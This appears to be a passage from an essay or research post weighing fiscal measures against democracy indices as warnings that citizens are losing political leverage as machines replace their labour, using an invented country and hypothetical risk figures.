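A measure can fail by raising an alarm when citizens have lost nothing, or by missing a real loss. Fiscal measures are prone to false alarms. An alarm set a little below the OECD's average labour-derived share would go off in Denmark, and an alarm for heavy reliance on rents would go off in Norway. Yet Nord and colleagues report that both were among the three countries with the highest liberal democracy scores in the world in 2025.

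Researchers could set the alarm to respond to changes instead of levels. In the invented country, the labour-derived share has fallen by five points by about year 7, roughly ten years before the president can carry out a crackdown with loyal forces alone. That would be a useful warning, but the share would fall just as much in a country that cut payroll taxes and raised VAT to make up the difference, even if everybody kept their job.

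Democracy indices would miss a decline in citizens' leverage until somebody took advantage of it. They do move sharply once institutions change. The largest one-year fall V-Dem has recorded on its liberal index, 0.49 points, was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. The country's high score until then accurately described its institutions but did not measure whether they could survive an invasion.

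Whether false warnings or missed declines matter more depends on how much harm each does. In a hypothetical group of 40 countries, citizens are losing leverage in four. A fiscal measure gives a warning for all four and for 12 of the others, so three quarters of its warnings are false. A democracy index gives no warnings and misses all four declines. If each false warning does one unit of harm, the fiscal measure is the better choice when each missed decline does more than three.

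A false alarm that led only to a parliamentary inquiry would do little harm, while a missed decline in leverage could be very hard to reverse once the police no longer needed many people. That favours accepting many false alarms. But a finance minister who had sat through several pointless inquiries might ignore the next warning, and a government that abolished a sensible tax because of a false alarm would do real damage.

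### Is a flat score the right answer?

The democracy index may be flat in the invented country because its citizens have lost nothing important. This is the earlier objection about voting. Politicians in year 20 still need votes to win office, and that one source of leverage may be enough. British pensioners, for example, got most of their winter fuel payments back without threatening to stop work.

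On this view, the fiscal measures exaggerate the loss of leverage, because employees whose employers deducted their tax could hardly use it as leverage.

The reply is again that votes may have force only because people could impose losses on a government that ignored them, and by year 20 a president who refused to leave after losing an election would not need soldiers who might disobey. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to lose less by rolling back civil liberties as citizens contribute less. If they are right, citizens' votes still have as much influence in ordinary times but less in a crisis.

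A long run of calm years is weak evidence about whether citizens have kept their leverage. Suppose that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a leader tries to hold on to power illegally, and that such an attempt would succeed one time in ten in year 0 but eight times in ten in year 20. Over a decade, the risk of losing democracy would be about 2 per cent under the conditions of year 0 and 15 per cent under those of year 20, yet the most likely result in both cases is ten years of flat scores.

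The flat score would therefore accurately describe how the country is governed in year 20. But it would not be evidence that citizens could still defend that way of governing, because hardly any of the index's components concern what would happen if somebody attacked it. For a few components, experts judge a hypothetical case, such as whether parliament would investigate if the executive broke the law, but they would probably base their answers on parliament's record, which is still good in this country.

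### Observations that would separate the two views

The two views make different predictions about what happens when citizens and their government want different things.

| Observation | If votes are enough | If votes need other leverage behind them |
|---|---|---|
| A leader loses an election after automating the police | Leaves as readily as leaders did before | Is more likely to resist |
| Voters remove a government for cutting a popular benefit | The new government restores it | The new government often keeps the cut |
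| The majority disagrees with the largest taxpayers | The majority wins as often as before | The majority wins less often |
| Machines replace both citizens and foreign workers | Only the foreigners, who can't vote, lose public services | Both groups lose services |

The behaviour of losing leaders would be the most direct test, but it would require data from many countries, and the evidence would come only after several democracies had failed. If 38 democracies spent a decade under the year 0 conditions, fewer than one would be expected to break down, compared with five or six under the year 20 conditions. The chance of four or more breakdowns would be less than 1 per cent under the year 0 conditions and more than 80 per cent under the year 20 conditions. These figures are based on invented risks.

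Benefit cuts happen more often and do less harm, but they are harder to interpret. A new government might keep an unpopular cut because it had run out of money. This is quite likely in the invented country, whose revenue falls from 44 to 38 per cent of value added. Researchers would learn more from cuts made by governments that could easily afford to reverse them.

The majority might win disagreements with large taxpayers less often even if citizens' votes were as secure as ever. For example, three firms might now supply a fifth of the revenue and gain influence by threatening to leave. To test whether this pressure was the cause, researchers could look at issues in which the large firms have no particular interest, such as sentencing or school holidays. If the government also became less responsive to the majority on those issues, pressure from the firms would be a less likely cause.

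Comparing citizens with foreign workers doesn't require a crisis. Both groups would lose their economic importance at about the same time, but only citizens could vote. If citizens kept their clinics and schools while those serving foreigners closed, the vote would seem to be protecting citizens. But the gap in services might exist because voters care less about foreigners, so researchers would need to check whether it widened as machines replaced both groups, and whether it narrowed in places that gave foreign residents the vote in local elections.
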